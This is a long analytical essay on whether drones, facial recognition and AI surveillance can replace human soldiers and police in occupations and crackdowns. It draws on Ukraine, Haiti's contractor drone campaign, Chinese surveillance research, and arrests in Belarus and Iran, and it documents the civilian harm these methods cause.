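Military planners have long used a rule that an occupier facing serious resistance needs a force ratio of about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The rule owes much to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the research organisation RAND. He argued that the force needed depends more on the size of the population than on the number of rebels, because the task is to protect and control everybody.

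Quinlivan compared the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 people in past cases. Peaceful countries manage with a few police officers per 1,000. Britain had about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 in Malaya in the 1950s and in Northern Ireland, where it kept up that ratio for decades. The US Army and Marine Corps adopted the figure in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual, noting that 20 per 1,000 is often considered the minimum but that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation.

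The evidence for the rule is weak. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Denser forces did somewhat better on average, but he found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or any other level, above which success became much more likely. Governments have won with far fewer troops than that and lost with more. The American occupation of Japan after 1945 had roughly five soldiers per 1,000 people and met almost no violent resistance, because the emperor had told his subjects to accept defeat and the Japanese civil service and police kept working.

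The rule is still useful for comparing the front with an occupation. Estimates of the front's length range from about 1,100 to 1,200 km. At six infantry per kilometre, the lowest density analysts have reported, holding 1,100 km takes 6,600 soldiers. At the rule's 20 per 1,000 residents, those soldiers could police 330,000 people, slightly more than lived in the city of Kherson before the invasion. For 1,200 km, the figures are 7,200 soldiers and 360,000 people.

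By this rule, the infantry who hold a line across a whole country would be enough to control one medium-sized city. But force ratios normally count the whole force, including drivers and headquarters staff, and infantry in forward positions make up less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's force. Adding drone crews and their technicians changes the result a great deal, as the table shows. Its middle row assumes 50 of these people per kilometre, a figure chosen only for illustration.

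| Who counts | Number of people | Population they could police at 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry in forward positions, six per kilometre | 6,600 | 330,000 |
| The same infantry plus 50 drone and support soldiers per kilometre | 61,600 | about 3.1 million |
| All of Ukraine's armed forces | about 1 million | about 50 million |

The whole force would be more than large enough to police Ukraine, so this calculation cannot prove that holding a front takes fewer people than controlling a population. It shows only that the small number of people that seems enough to hold the front is the wrong number to compare with an occupation.

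The calculation also assumes that drones would not help the police. Every case behind the rule dates from before cheap drones, and a patrol that can call up a camera within a minute can probably cover more streets. If drones let each enforcer do the work of ten, an occupier would need two enforcers per 1,000 residents, fewer than the number of police most European countries have in peacetime, and 6,600 could police 3.3 million people. Nobody has measured the real gain, but it is likely to be large for watching roads and small for questioning suspects or checking papers.

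Russia does not publish how many enforcers it keeps in occupied Ukraine. In January 2024 Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, estimated that Russia had 462,000 soldiers there, including those in Crimea, and another 35,000 members of Rosgvardia, its national guard, to keep the occupation running. Ukraine's human rights commissioner has put the population under occupation at about 6 million, though nobody can count it properly. On these estimates there are roughly six Rosgvardia members per 1,000 inhabitants, or nine if only 4 million people remain.

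Both results are far below 20, and Russia has kept control anyway, which fits Friedman's finding. However, the figure leaves out the ordinary police, the FSB, the prison guards, the local people who work for them, and the army. Adding the soldiers gives more than 80 enforcers per 1,000. Most of the soldiers are there to fight Ukraine, but an inhabitant thinking of rebelling knows they are only a few hours' drive away.

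The army has not shrunk as drones have spread. In September 2025 Putin said more than 700,000 Russian troops were at the front. His figure and Skibitskyi's come from opposite sides and may not count the same people, but there is little doubt about the trend.

### Haiti, where one side has nearly all the drones

Russia uses its drones against a modern army, and its occupation began before it had many drones. Haiti's government has used drones in a way closer to how a ruler might use them at home. After President Jovenel Moïse was assassinated in 2021, gangs grew powerful and took over most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In 2025 Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up a task force to attack the gangs with explosive drones. He brought in Vectus Global, a private security firm owned by Erik Prince, who founded the military contractor Blackwater.

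The explosive-drone campaign against gangs in Haiti began on 1 March 2025, and nearly 200 foreign contractors work on it with a few Haitian police officers, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), an Italian report from Port-au-Prince. They seldom appear in the streets and spend most of their time in a hotel that no longer takes guests.

This is a favourable test for drones. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs made significant use of drones. The task force is also outside the normal oversight of the police, and its contractors are foreigners, so they are less likely than local police to refuse an order.

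Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 2025 and 21 January 2026, almost nine per operation. Il Post notes that an FPV drone in Ukraine usually kills one person, and attributes the difference to the crowded districts where the gangs live. Attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews. The deadliest attack killed 57 people.

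The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups, according to Human Rights Watch figures quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026). Together they make up about 5 per cent of those killed. The true share is probably higher, since the count includes only people whose lack of gang ties the researchers could establish. BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, found at least 39 ordinary residents among the drones' victims in July to September 2025 alone (*Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital*). Victims' relatives and gang members told Il Post that the contractors had killed hundreds of civilians, though gang members have an obvious reason to say so.

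Later figures are lower. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports that the drones killed or injured nine people without gang ties in April to June 2026, six of them children. All security operations that quarter killed or injured at least 95 such people, so drones caused roughly a tenth of the harm to bystanders. Police officers and other forces on the ground probably caused most of the rest. This doesn't prove that drones put bystanders at less risk, because BINUH's summary does not give the number of drone operations.

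Ten months of drone strikes did not restore the Haitian government's control of its capital. Hürriyet Daily News reported in March 2026 that gangs controlled 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince, compared with a UN estimate of about 85 per cent early in 2025. Gangs had also spread well beyond the city, and the security forces had yet to capture a major gang leader, according to The Star's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026), a Reuters report.

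The drones may have stopped things from getting worse. HaitiLibre (2025) reported from BINUH's figures that the gangs made no advance inside the capital from July to September 2025 and lost some neighbourhoods, although their attacks spread through the countryside. In the spring of 2026 security operations limited the gangs in the districts of Delmas and Tabarre, but gangs kept expanding in the Artibonite region to the north and raided part of the south-east for the first time.

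Killings also fell only slightly. BINUH counted 1,247 deaths across Haiti in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Sécurité : 1 167 morts et 459 blessés recensés au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026), 1,167 in the same quarter of 2026. These totals include gang members whom the security forces killed, so a more aggressive campaign would raise them even if ordinary people were becoming safer. But in the spring of 2026 gang attacks still caused 55 per cent of all deaths and injuries.

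The government's position improved quickly in the autumn, after El Salvador sent about 2,500 soldiers in late October. By mid-November Haitian police had retaken the national stadium from the gangs after two years, and Salvadoran troops were guarding it (Rojas 2026, *Haiti Police Retake Stadium From Gangs*). In early December Haiti's army announced that it had recovered the main prison (Grace 2026, *HAITI*). At the same time Salvadoran soldiers, Haitian police, the coast guard and Vectus Global took a power plant and the coast guard headquarters in Carrefour, on the edge of the capital. Helicopters fired during that attack (ABC News 2026, *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate*).

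Some residents have gone back to look at their ruined homes, and workers are clearing the grounds of a big public hospital, according to ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life as forces sharpen attacks* (2026). The report lists vigilantes and a UN-backed gang suppression force among the others who helped drive the gangs out. The UN-backed force uses drones only for reconnaissance, and it arrested 40 suspected gang members in one operation north of the airport.

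Contractors had flown armed drones for almost 20 months before the Salvadorans came, and the government regained more in the following six weeks than in all that time. Soldiers on the ground are the most natural explanation, but the drones also contributed. They had been killing gang members since March 2025, and the gangs abandoned the central districts that the drones had attacked most often. Security forces also killed a gang leader, Mathias Saintil, in November during operations that used explosive drones, according to Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026). A clergyman and longtime resident of Haiti told Il Post that drones had enabled police to take a mountain post near Kenscoff, south of the capital, from which they watch who is moving towards the city. People had to enter each of these places after the drones were used.

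Keeping the ground may be harder. Greater Port-au-Prince has around 3 million inhabitants, so it would need 60,000 soldiers and police under the rule of 20 per 1,000. The Salvadorans and the UN-backed force would total 8,000 if the UN-backed force reached its full authorised strength of about 5,500. That is fewer than three per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting the Haitian police. The rule is too crude to show that they will fail, but the same clergyman doubts that they have enough people to stay in the districts they have taken.

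Carlos Ruiz Massieu, the UN's envoy to Haiti, drew a similar lesson from massacres in Kenscoff and elsewhere during the summer. He called for a stronger state presence in "recently liberated areas", as Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports. In Carrefour the state has to replace a gang that ran its own system of government. The police will need a new station, because gangs set fire to the old one, which had been without officers for more than three years.

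## Telling opponents from other civilians

Drone crews hunting gangs in Haiti can look for people with guns in gang-held districts, yet they have still killed dozens of people who belonged to no gang. Most of a ruler's opponents at home would be harder to identify because they carry no guns, control no territory, and live and work among other civilians.

### At the front and in a city

At the front in Ukraine, where few civilians are left, a drone pilot can usually recognise an enemy by his uniform, position or movements. The Russian crews attacking Kherson did not have to make this judgement, because they treated anyone who had stayed as a target.

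These clues don't work in a city away from the fighting. Somebody organising an illegal strike wears ordinary clothes and lives at an ordinary address. She is an opponent because of what she has said and to whom, and from above her meeting looks much like any other social gathering.

Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), calls this the "identification problem". He writes about guerrilla wars, in which fighters hide among civilians and there is no front line. He quotes an Indian officer in Kashmir who thought very few terrorists were left in the region. When a journalist asked why the government still kept half a million men there, the officer said it was because "you don't know who they are". The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. In 1993 Britain's domestic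 intelligence service revealed that it spent 44 per cent of its budget on the IRA, which had around 600 fighters.

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to which side they support. Kalyvas cites an American officer's account of a Vietnamese village where a farmer might sit under a communist banner at midnight, posing as an outraged peasant, and vote in a government election the next morning. The communists reported that 90 per cent of the villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 per cent had voted. Camera footage of the farmer at both events would not have shown which side he was on.

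### Why informers need protection

An armed group or government can get the information it needs for selective violence from physical evidence such as photographs and captured documents, from people it coerces, or from people who volunteer it. Kalyvas thinks the last source is the most common and probably the most effective. In Northern Ireland, informers reportedly supplied more than two-thirds of the intelligence on the IRA, although the British also had modern electronic equipment.

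Many informers act from private motives. In occupied Norway, a woman told the Germans about British agents after she did not receive her share of the coffee they had brought to her village. Her information was correct, and the Germans burned the village and deported all its men. Other informers make false accusations to get rid of a rival or a creditor. An American officer in Iraq said that of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out.

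In Kalyvas's theory, fear of retaliation deters informers. A denounced person's family can denounce the informer to the other side, so people inform only if the side they help can protect them. Kalyvas divides territory into five zones, from full government control to full rebel control, and expects selective violence to be most common where one side dominates but the other can still reach people. Informers there feel fairly safe and still have opponents to name. Where the two sides are equally strong, nobody dares to inform. Where one side has full control, it can catch opponents without much help from informers, and few people risk opposing it.

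Kalyvas also models the choice to oppose. Let *i* be what a person gains by secretly helping the other side, *u* the harm if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. Helping is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *i* is greater than *p* × *u*. If the harm is ten times the gain, a one-in-eleven chance of being caught is enough to deter anyone who reasons this way. A ruler therefore needs a reliable way to catch some opponents, but not all of them.

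A ruler who controls a district only from the air would have serious difficulty protecting informers. Drones can kill the people who threaten an informer, if the crews know who they are, but they cannot give the informer a safe place to sleep. Anonymous phone tips would reduce the danger but also make it easier to lie. The danger would fall most in large cities, where neighbours are less likely to guess who talked than in a village.

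### Can surveillance replace informers?

China is the best place to study this because its police have bought a huge amount of surveillance technology and researchers can trace many of the purchases. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats. Police in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest there.

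Comparing places that had a lot of facial recognition with places that had little would not show whether it reduced later unrest, since police buy it where they expect trouble. The study used the weather instead. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether people in a given place also protest. Weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition, roughly the difference between an average stock and a fairly high one, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half, but cameras alone made no measurable difference. Facial recognition that banks, hospitals and schools had bought did not reduce unrest either, so the result probably does not come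 from police in richer or better-run places having more technology of every kind.

Police departments that bought surveillance technology hired fewer people a year later, and desk officers made up a larger share of the recruits. This is some of the best evidence that surveillance can replace enforcers, especially those on patrol. But a police force can hire fewer people without shrinking, and somebody still had to act on what the software found. Although the weather is more or less random, the purchases are not, so some other feature of the heavily equipped places may explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

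Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examined how local governments used such information. China's Golden Shield Project connected population files to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and later added street cameras. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it.

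After the project's first phase, spending on local police, prosecutors and courts rose by about 4 to 12 per cent more in the counties that had completed it. After the street cameras arrived, the number of recorded political prisoners almost doubled compared with counties outside the pilot scheme, an increase of about 0.1 prisoners per county per year against an average of 0.13. These numbers are tiny, and the database surely misses many cases, but in the scheme's largest wave the two groups of counties had followed almost the same trend before the cameras were ready. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not tell which from the data.

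Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell radical opponents from mild critics has to keep everyone content with pensions and public services, while a ruler who can identify the radicals can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties with the system. If Xu is right, surveillance makes a ruler less dependent on the public's goodwill, but it does not obviously make the ruler less dependent on police, since spending on them went up.

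For *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without facial recognition kept protesters away only from the most heavily watched places, within about 200 metres, and some of the protests seem to have moved a little further off. These findings are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the weather study, but both suggest that cameras are much more useful to a ruler when software can identify the people they film.

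Identifying someone is still a long way from knowing what they think. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates, mainly from local government yearbooks, that China has up to 15 million informers, about one for every hundred people. He thinks people can defeat surveillance technology fairly easily by wearing a mask or hat or wrapping a phone in foil, but cannot tell which colleagues are informers. His point about masks is quickly becoming outdated, because software has become much better at recognising covered faces. His more lasting objection is that the system watches people the police already suspect, about 1 per cent of the population, and cannot foresee a threat from anyone else. He thinks raising that share to 2 per cent could overwhelm the system.

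People on such lists can have several cameras outside their own front doors, according to Chinascope's summary of an April 2026 Radio Free Asia report. For *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) interviewed local surveillance workers, who patrol neighbourhoods in red armbands or vests and also visit residents whom the government considers a threat. Many of them start each month with ten points and lose one if they skip these visits, or up to five if a complaint turns into a collective protest. Guo found that both cameras and workers reduced protests, but only more workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. The workers can promise to fix the problem or warn the person who complained, and they know the residents well enough to judge which will work.

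Han Zhang makes a similar argument, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Information prevents protests only if somebody acts on it, and rulers used to have little way to check whether their local agents patrolled and reported. Phones that record agents' locations make this much easier. As well as helping a ruler control the public, digital surveillance may therefore help the ruler control human enforcers rather than replace them.

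Large language models are taking over the work of directing police units in China, and officers increasingly watch screens in command centres, much as drone pilots do, according to *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026) ("China's AI-powered surveillance state"). Such models can also read far more messages than any secret police force could by hand, which makes it easier to learn the opinions of someone whose face has been recognised than it was in the years the Chinese studies cover.

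Other rulers cannot simply buy China's system. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese equipment is cheap and would help any authoritarian government, but that the system also depends on the party's organisation. Like the studies of bombing in Chechnya and Vietnam, the research on China comes from places full of enforcers. In Kalyvas's terms, China is a zone of full control, where the police can detain almost anyone they identify. The studies cannot show how well the same cameras would work for an occupier with few people on the ground.

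### What drones can recognise

A drone could carry facial-recognition software, but its small, moving camera usually looks down on the tops of people's heads. It is easier to get a person's address from a file or their location from a phone network and send the drone there. Minxin Pei told Cheung that police in Shanghai know a traveller from Beijing has arrived as soon as the traveller's phone is switched on.

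The object-recognition software on attack drones in Ukraine can distinguish a person from a lorry, but not a dissident from his neighbour. A regime can use a drone against a named person, but it has to get the name from another source, and the drone will act on any mistake in that source.

### A small error rate in a large city

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 1,000 organisers of a banned movement. A surveillance system flags 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers and 9,990 other residents, so only about 9 per cent of the 10,980 people on the list are organisers.

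The list is still useful because it shrinks the search from a million people to about eleven thousand. If the police question everyone on it, with two officers spending an hour on each person, a team of 100 officers can finish in under six working weeks. The 9,990 people flagged by mistake lose an afternoon or spend a night in a cell. Some will be angry, but the police can release them.

A wrong match can still do harm. In February 2023 six police officers in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she knew nothing about, because facial recognition had matched her to video from a petrol station. They held her for 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges a month later, according to Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It's time to fight back*. Salon (2026) reports that American police have arrested scores of people with the help of such software, and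 that many of them were miles from the crime.

If drones strike flagged people without further checks, they kill ten other residents for every organiser. Nobody can undo a mistaken killing, and few people will learn that it was a mistake.

A second test of the same quality would raise the share of organisers on the list from 9 to 91 per cent, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The odds that a given resident is an organiser are 1 to 999 before any test, and each failed test multiplies them by 99, because an organiser is 99 times as likely as anyone else to fail.

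| What the police require before acting | Organisers on the list | Other people on the list | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two flags, with unrelated mistakes | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two flags, where the second clears only half of the people wrongly flagged | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Three flags, with unrelated mistakes | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |
| A place on an old blacklist of 10,000 people, 900 of them organisers, and one flag | 891 | 91 | 91% |

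It is hard to build identification systems whose mistakes are unrelated. Someone who shares a flat with an organiser will appear in the same photographs, phone records and travel data, so three systems may flag that person for the same innocent reason. A witness to a meeting or an officer who searches the flat can supply the evidence these systems lack, but the regime would still depend on people.

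The blacklist is as effective as a second test, because the police start with a smaller group that contains a higher proportion of organisers. But it leaves out 100 organisers the police have never heard of, which is Pei's objection.

The 99 per cent figure is also generous. Engineers can measure how often software matches a face correctly because they know whose face it is. They can check a loyalty test for secret organisers only against those the police have already caught, who may have been the careless ones. Better AI would reduce the errors, perhaps greatly, if it could read nearly everything people write. But for 99 per cent of the people on the list to be organisers, a single test could wrongly flag only about one resident in 100,000.

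Israel reportedly struck from such a list in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 wrote, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a sample check had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that they often spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, up to about 3,700 names were wrong, even though the army had far more data on Gaza's residents than a drone camera could collect.

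### Would a ruler mind the errors?

A ruler who wants people to be afraid may find 9,990 mistakes acceptable. "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly" was a popular slogan among some Vietnamese insurgents, and Kalyvas gives good evidence that inaccurate violence can work. The IRA killed many alleged informers between 1916 and 1923. British intelligence concluded in 1921 that all but one of those killed had given no information, but that the killings had been highly effective at stopping others from talking.

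Kalyvas explains this by what people believe about the victims. If they think the killers choose carefully, they assume a dead neighbour must have done something. An Algerian recalled thinking that people killed as traitors by the FLN, the independence movement, really were traitors: "they must have been, since the FLN executed them". Kalyvas argues that this belief survives if the killers have local agents, if they avoid obvious mistakes, and if real opposition is secret enough that nobody can check.

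A ruler who relied on drones would easily meet the last condition, since organisers in a city keep quiet about what they do. Cameras and phones might replace local agents in people's minds, because many already assume that the state hears everything. The system would be weakest at avoiding obvious mistakes. A local official might notice that a name on the list belongs to a loyal party member's aunt, but if a machine goes straight from flagging someone to striking them, no one has a chance to object.

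The model can also include the risk to people who stay out of politics. If *q* is the chance that such a person is punished anyway, opposing the ruler is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *i* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *u*. The difference between the two risks is what deters people. In the imaginary city an organiser has a 99 per cent chance of being hit and everyone else a 1 per cent chance, so keeping quiet is much safer even though ten out of eleven victims are innocent. On these numbers, the ruler's indifference to error would be brutal but rational.

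The difference shrinks quickly under more realistic assumptions. Suppose that the system catches only 10 per cent of organisers, because they hide, and that the punishment is ten times as large as the gain from organising. That is just enough to deter people if the innocent are safe, but not if 2 per cent of the innocent are hit as well. Repeated testing also raises the risk to the innocent. If the ruler ran the 1 per cent test every month, with mistakes falling at random, someone who never did anything would have an 11 per cent chance of a strike within a year and 45 per cent within five.

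Residents would see who died but not these percentages, and most of the dead would be people whose friends knew them to be harmless. Kalyvas writes that when violence is indiscriminate, obeying is "almost as unsafe" as not obeying, and that people will turn to a rival who can protect them. In Vietnam, a village chief recalled that officials would torture falsely accused people until they confessed, and that many villagers joined the communists to avoid arrest, not because they liked them. A Guatemalan woman joined the guerrillas to avoid being killed after a personal enemy denounced her to the army.

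She could join guerrillas, but in a city with no armed opposition, frightened people would be more likely to leave or bribe whoever could take their names off the list.

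## Arrests, crowds and prisons

Police can undo a mistaken arrest but not a mistaken killing. Rulers also have selfish reasons to prefer arrests, and nearly all arrest far more people than they kill.

### What a prisoner is worth

Interrogators can make a prisoner name other people. In Iran they also film confessions, which state television broadcasts to frighten everyone else. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed 139 such films from a single crackdown. One prisoner said that interrogators wrote the confessions and used an electric shock weapon on the head of anyone who refused to sign. A ruler could now use AI to fake a confession without a prisoner, but the police would not learn any names that way.

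Rulers also trade prisoners for concessions. Belarus held 1,227 political prisoners in December 2025, according to a human rights group cited by Cyprus Mail (2025). President Alexander Lukashenko freed 123 that month, as the United States lifted sanctions on Belarusian potash, a fertiliser ingredient. He freed another 250 in March 2026 in exchange for further sanctions relief (Bohner, 2026). President Trump had called the prisoners "hostages". The government also expelled some of those it freed and cancelled their passports (Euronews, 2026), so Lukashenko gained sanctions relief while removing opponents from the country.

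A ruler can still kill prisoners later. Iranian courts reportedly sentenced more than 800 protesters to death in January 2026, and the government halted the executions after American threats. By September it had executed at least 29 men over the protests, five of them in public, according to UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Killing people in the street is riskier, because a funeral gives a crowd a reason to gather. In Iran in 1978, mourners marched forty days after the Shah's forces killed demonstrators. The forces killed some of the mourners, which led to another march forty days later, and the Shah fled the following January. A death in custody can have the same effect. Mahsa Amini died in September 2022 after Iran's morality police arrested her over her headscarf. At least 551 people died in the protests that followed, according to *Situation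 of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Sato, 2026), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on the country.

Iranian officials tried to prevent such funerals in 2026. Sato received reports that they forced families to bury children in secret. Officials also demanded the equivalent of $5,000 to $7,000 for a body, apparently to make relatives sign statements that the dead person had belonged to the Basij, a pro-government militia. Holding a body gave the authorities some power over a family, though much less than holding a living prisoner would.

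### Belarus in 2020 and Iran in 2026

In Belarus, the police relied almost entirely on arrests. Hundreds of thousands of people protested after Lukashenko claimed victory in the August 2020 presidential election. Police arrested 13,500 people in more than 100 places within six days, according to UN findings summarised by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The total passed 37,000 within a year, or about one in every 250 inhabitants. Human rights groups attribute only a handful of deaths to the crackdown.

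Global Issues' *Belarus* (2022) reports that the arrests were largely random, with officers chasing and overpowering anyone within reach. Random arrests don't require police to identify opponents, but they need many officers, and they also frighten people who have done nothing. Between 200,000 and 500,000 people left Belarus afterwards, according to estimates cited by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA.

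Iran's government killed far more protesters than Lukashenko's did. Protests over economic hardship began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. Security forces carried out massacres on 8 and 9 January, while the authorities shut down nearly all communications. The government put the dead at 3,117 and blamed "terrorists" for most of the deaths. *Day 50 of the Protests*, by HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, lists 7,015 confirmed deaths by mid-February and another 11,744 under review. The UK government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January, and Salari (2026), in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, reports figures above 30,000. The official number is almost certainly too low, since activists confirmed more than twice as many deaths despite the shutdown,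 but the highest estimates are much harder to check.

Estimates of arrests vary even more. Iranian media reported about 3,000 by 16 January, while HRANA counted 53,552 by mid-February. The judiciary said in February that it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution.

By HRANA's count, Iranian forces arrested about eight people for every protester confirmed dead. The ratio falls below three if all the cases under review turn out to be deaths, and below two if 30,000 people died. So the government probably arrested more people than it killed, even during one of the deadliest crackdowns on protest in recent history.

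Drones could have done much of the killing, because shooting into a crowd doesn't require knowing who is in it. Sato describes men firing rifles from rooftops and machine guns from vehicles into unarmed crowds. The shootings seem to have cleared most of the streets, and the Islamic Republic was still in power that autumn, so mass killing does not always bring a ruler down. But the security forces kept arresting people for weeks afterwards, many of them at home. They evidently thought that shooting into crowds had not dealt with the people who organised, treated or filmed the protesters.

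### The steps of an arrest

A small woman in Razavi Khorasan province told Human Rights Watch that five or six men from the security forces beat her with batons and gun stocks, forced her face down, handcuffed her behind her back and took her to a vehicle. When she objected, they hit her in the face with a shield. The arrest was needlessly brutal, but even a careful one takes several officers, who must restrain and transport the person as well as seize them.

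| Step | What it involves | What machines do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Learn who the person is and where | A large part, with cameras, face recognition and phone data |
| Reach | Get to the person, often behind a locked door | Drones reach people outdoors easily. Some police robots can climb stairs and search a house |
| Stop | Keep the person from leaving | They can threaten or injure, or lock a gate |
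| Restrain | Take hold of the person and handcuff them | Almost nothing in ordinary policing |
| Search | Check clothes, bags, rooms and phones | Scanners and software help once officers have the person and the phone |
| Move | Take the person to a cell | They can guide someone who is willing to walk |
| Hold | Lock up, feed and treat the prisoner | They lock doors and watch. People do most of the rest |
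| Charge | Write up a case and get a verdict | Software can draft the papers, and a court can sit by video link |

In Iran, security forces used camera and drone footage to identify protesters. They also searched hospitals room by room, sometimes entering operating theatres, and seized lists of patients. According to HRANA, a member of parliament said the health ministry had refused to give Tehran's security council the medical records of the injured. However, Sato obtained an interior ministry directive ordering hospitals to hand over information.

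Many wounded protesters therefore stayed away from hospitals. Milad Ebrahimi, who had a gunshot wound, was at home in Kamyaran when Revolutionary Guards raided the house early on 1 February. They arrested him and brought him out, which a drone could not have done, and also arrested his brother for objecting.

Courts that disregard evidence can save labour with little need for AI. In October 2025 an Iranian court sentenced Zahra Shahbaz Tabari to death after a videoconference trial that lasted less than ten minutes. The main evidence was a piece of cloth with a slogan on it.

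In two American standoffs with armed men, robots spared police officers a dangerous approach, but neither robot made an arrest. In 2024, a man who had barricaded himself in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, knocked over a four-legged police robot and then shot it. Police filled the house with tear gas, and officers arrested him. In Dallas in 2016, police cornered a gunman who had killed five officers, then used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill him.

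The teams that make arrests are a fairly small part of a large crackdown. HRANA's total averages about 1,070 arrests a day. If each team of six made two a day, Iran would have needed about 3,200 officers to make them. Many more patrolled the streets, ran the checkpoints, searched phones and guarded the prisoners. Robots that could make arrests would therefore replace fewer people than one might expect, although those people are the officers who have to use force on someone face to face.

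### Why soldiers surrender to machines

The best evidence that machines can take prisoners comes from Ukraine. Two Russian soldiers surrendered to the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots in July 2025 "to avoid being blown up", according to the brigade's statement in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026). Defense One takes President Zelensky's April 2026 announcement to refer to the same operation, so it may not be a second case.

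A video from January 2026 shows another surrender, in which three Russian soldiers, one covered in blood, walk up to a Ukrainian ground robot armed with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes them taking off their gear and lying down beside it. That article calls the robot autonomous, but The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* (2026) describes a remote capture, which suggests that an operator was watching. The robot's manufacturer released the video and had a strong incentive to choose its best one.

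Near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers heard a machine gun close by and surrendered without knowing that a robot was firing it, a Ukrainian instructor says in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot then covered the Russians with their weapons and led them away. Like Lukashenko, Ukraine wants prisoners it can exchange, though it exchanges them for its own captured soldiers.

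All these Russians were probably choosing between surrender and death within minutes. They were cut off from help, and some were wounded. They had reason to expect the Ukrainians to keep them alive, and armies have long-established signals for surrender. The threat worked because the operators were clearly willing to carry it out.

Police usually want the person they are arresting alive, so if she stays at home and refuses to come out, a drone crew has no good option. She may also have more to fear from going with the police than from staying where she is. An Iranian protester who has heard about the torture and executions has good reason to hide, run or ask the neighbours for help. In a crowd, people may not know which of them the pilot is threatening, and a strike would also hit others nearby.

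Some people do hand themselves in when the police summon them. HRANA counted 11,053 summonses in Iran alongside the arrests. A ruler could enforce a summons with a drone instead of officers, by threatening to destroy the house of anyone who didn't report to the police station by noon. Many would go, particularly those who expected a fine or a short sentence. The threat would work worst on committed opponents, who expect the harshest treatment. The ruler would have to kill some of those who stayed away or lose all credibility, and the killings would lead to the funerals that arrests are meant to avoid.

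### Drones over crowds

To break up a crowd, police only need to make a place unpleasant enough for people to leave. This is a mild form of area denial, so drones are much better suited to it than to arrests.

Albanian police dropped tear gas from drones for the first time in Tirana on 28 November 2026, in addition to using water cannon and grenades from the ground, according to Sula's *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (2026). Thousands of people had gathered to demand the resignation of Prime Minister Edi Rama, and some threw stones and petrol bombs. The protests had begun in May over a tourism project linked to Jared Kushner, the American president's son-in-law, and had grown to include students angry about corruption and poor public services. Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) reports that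 each drone dropped six canisters, then flew back to the roof of a ministry to collect six more.

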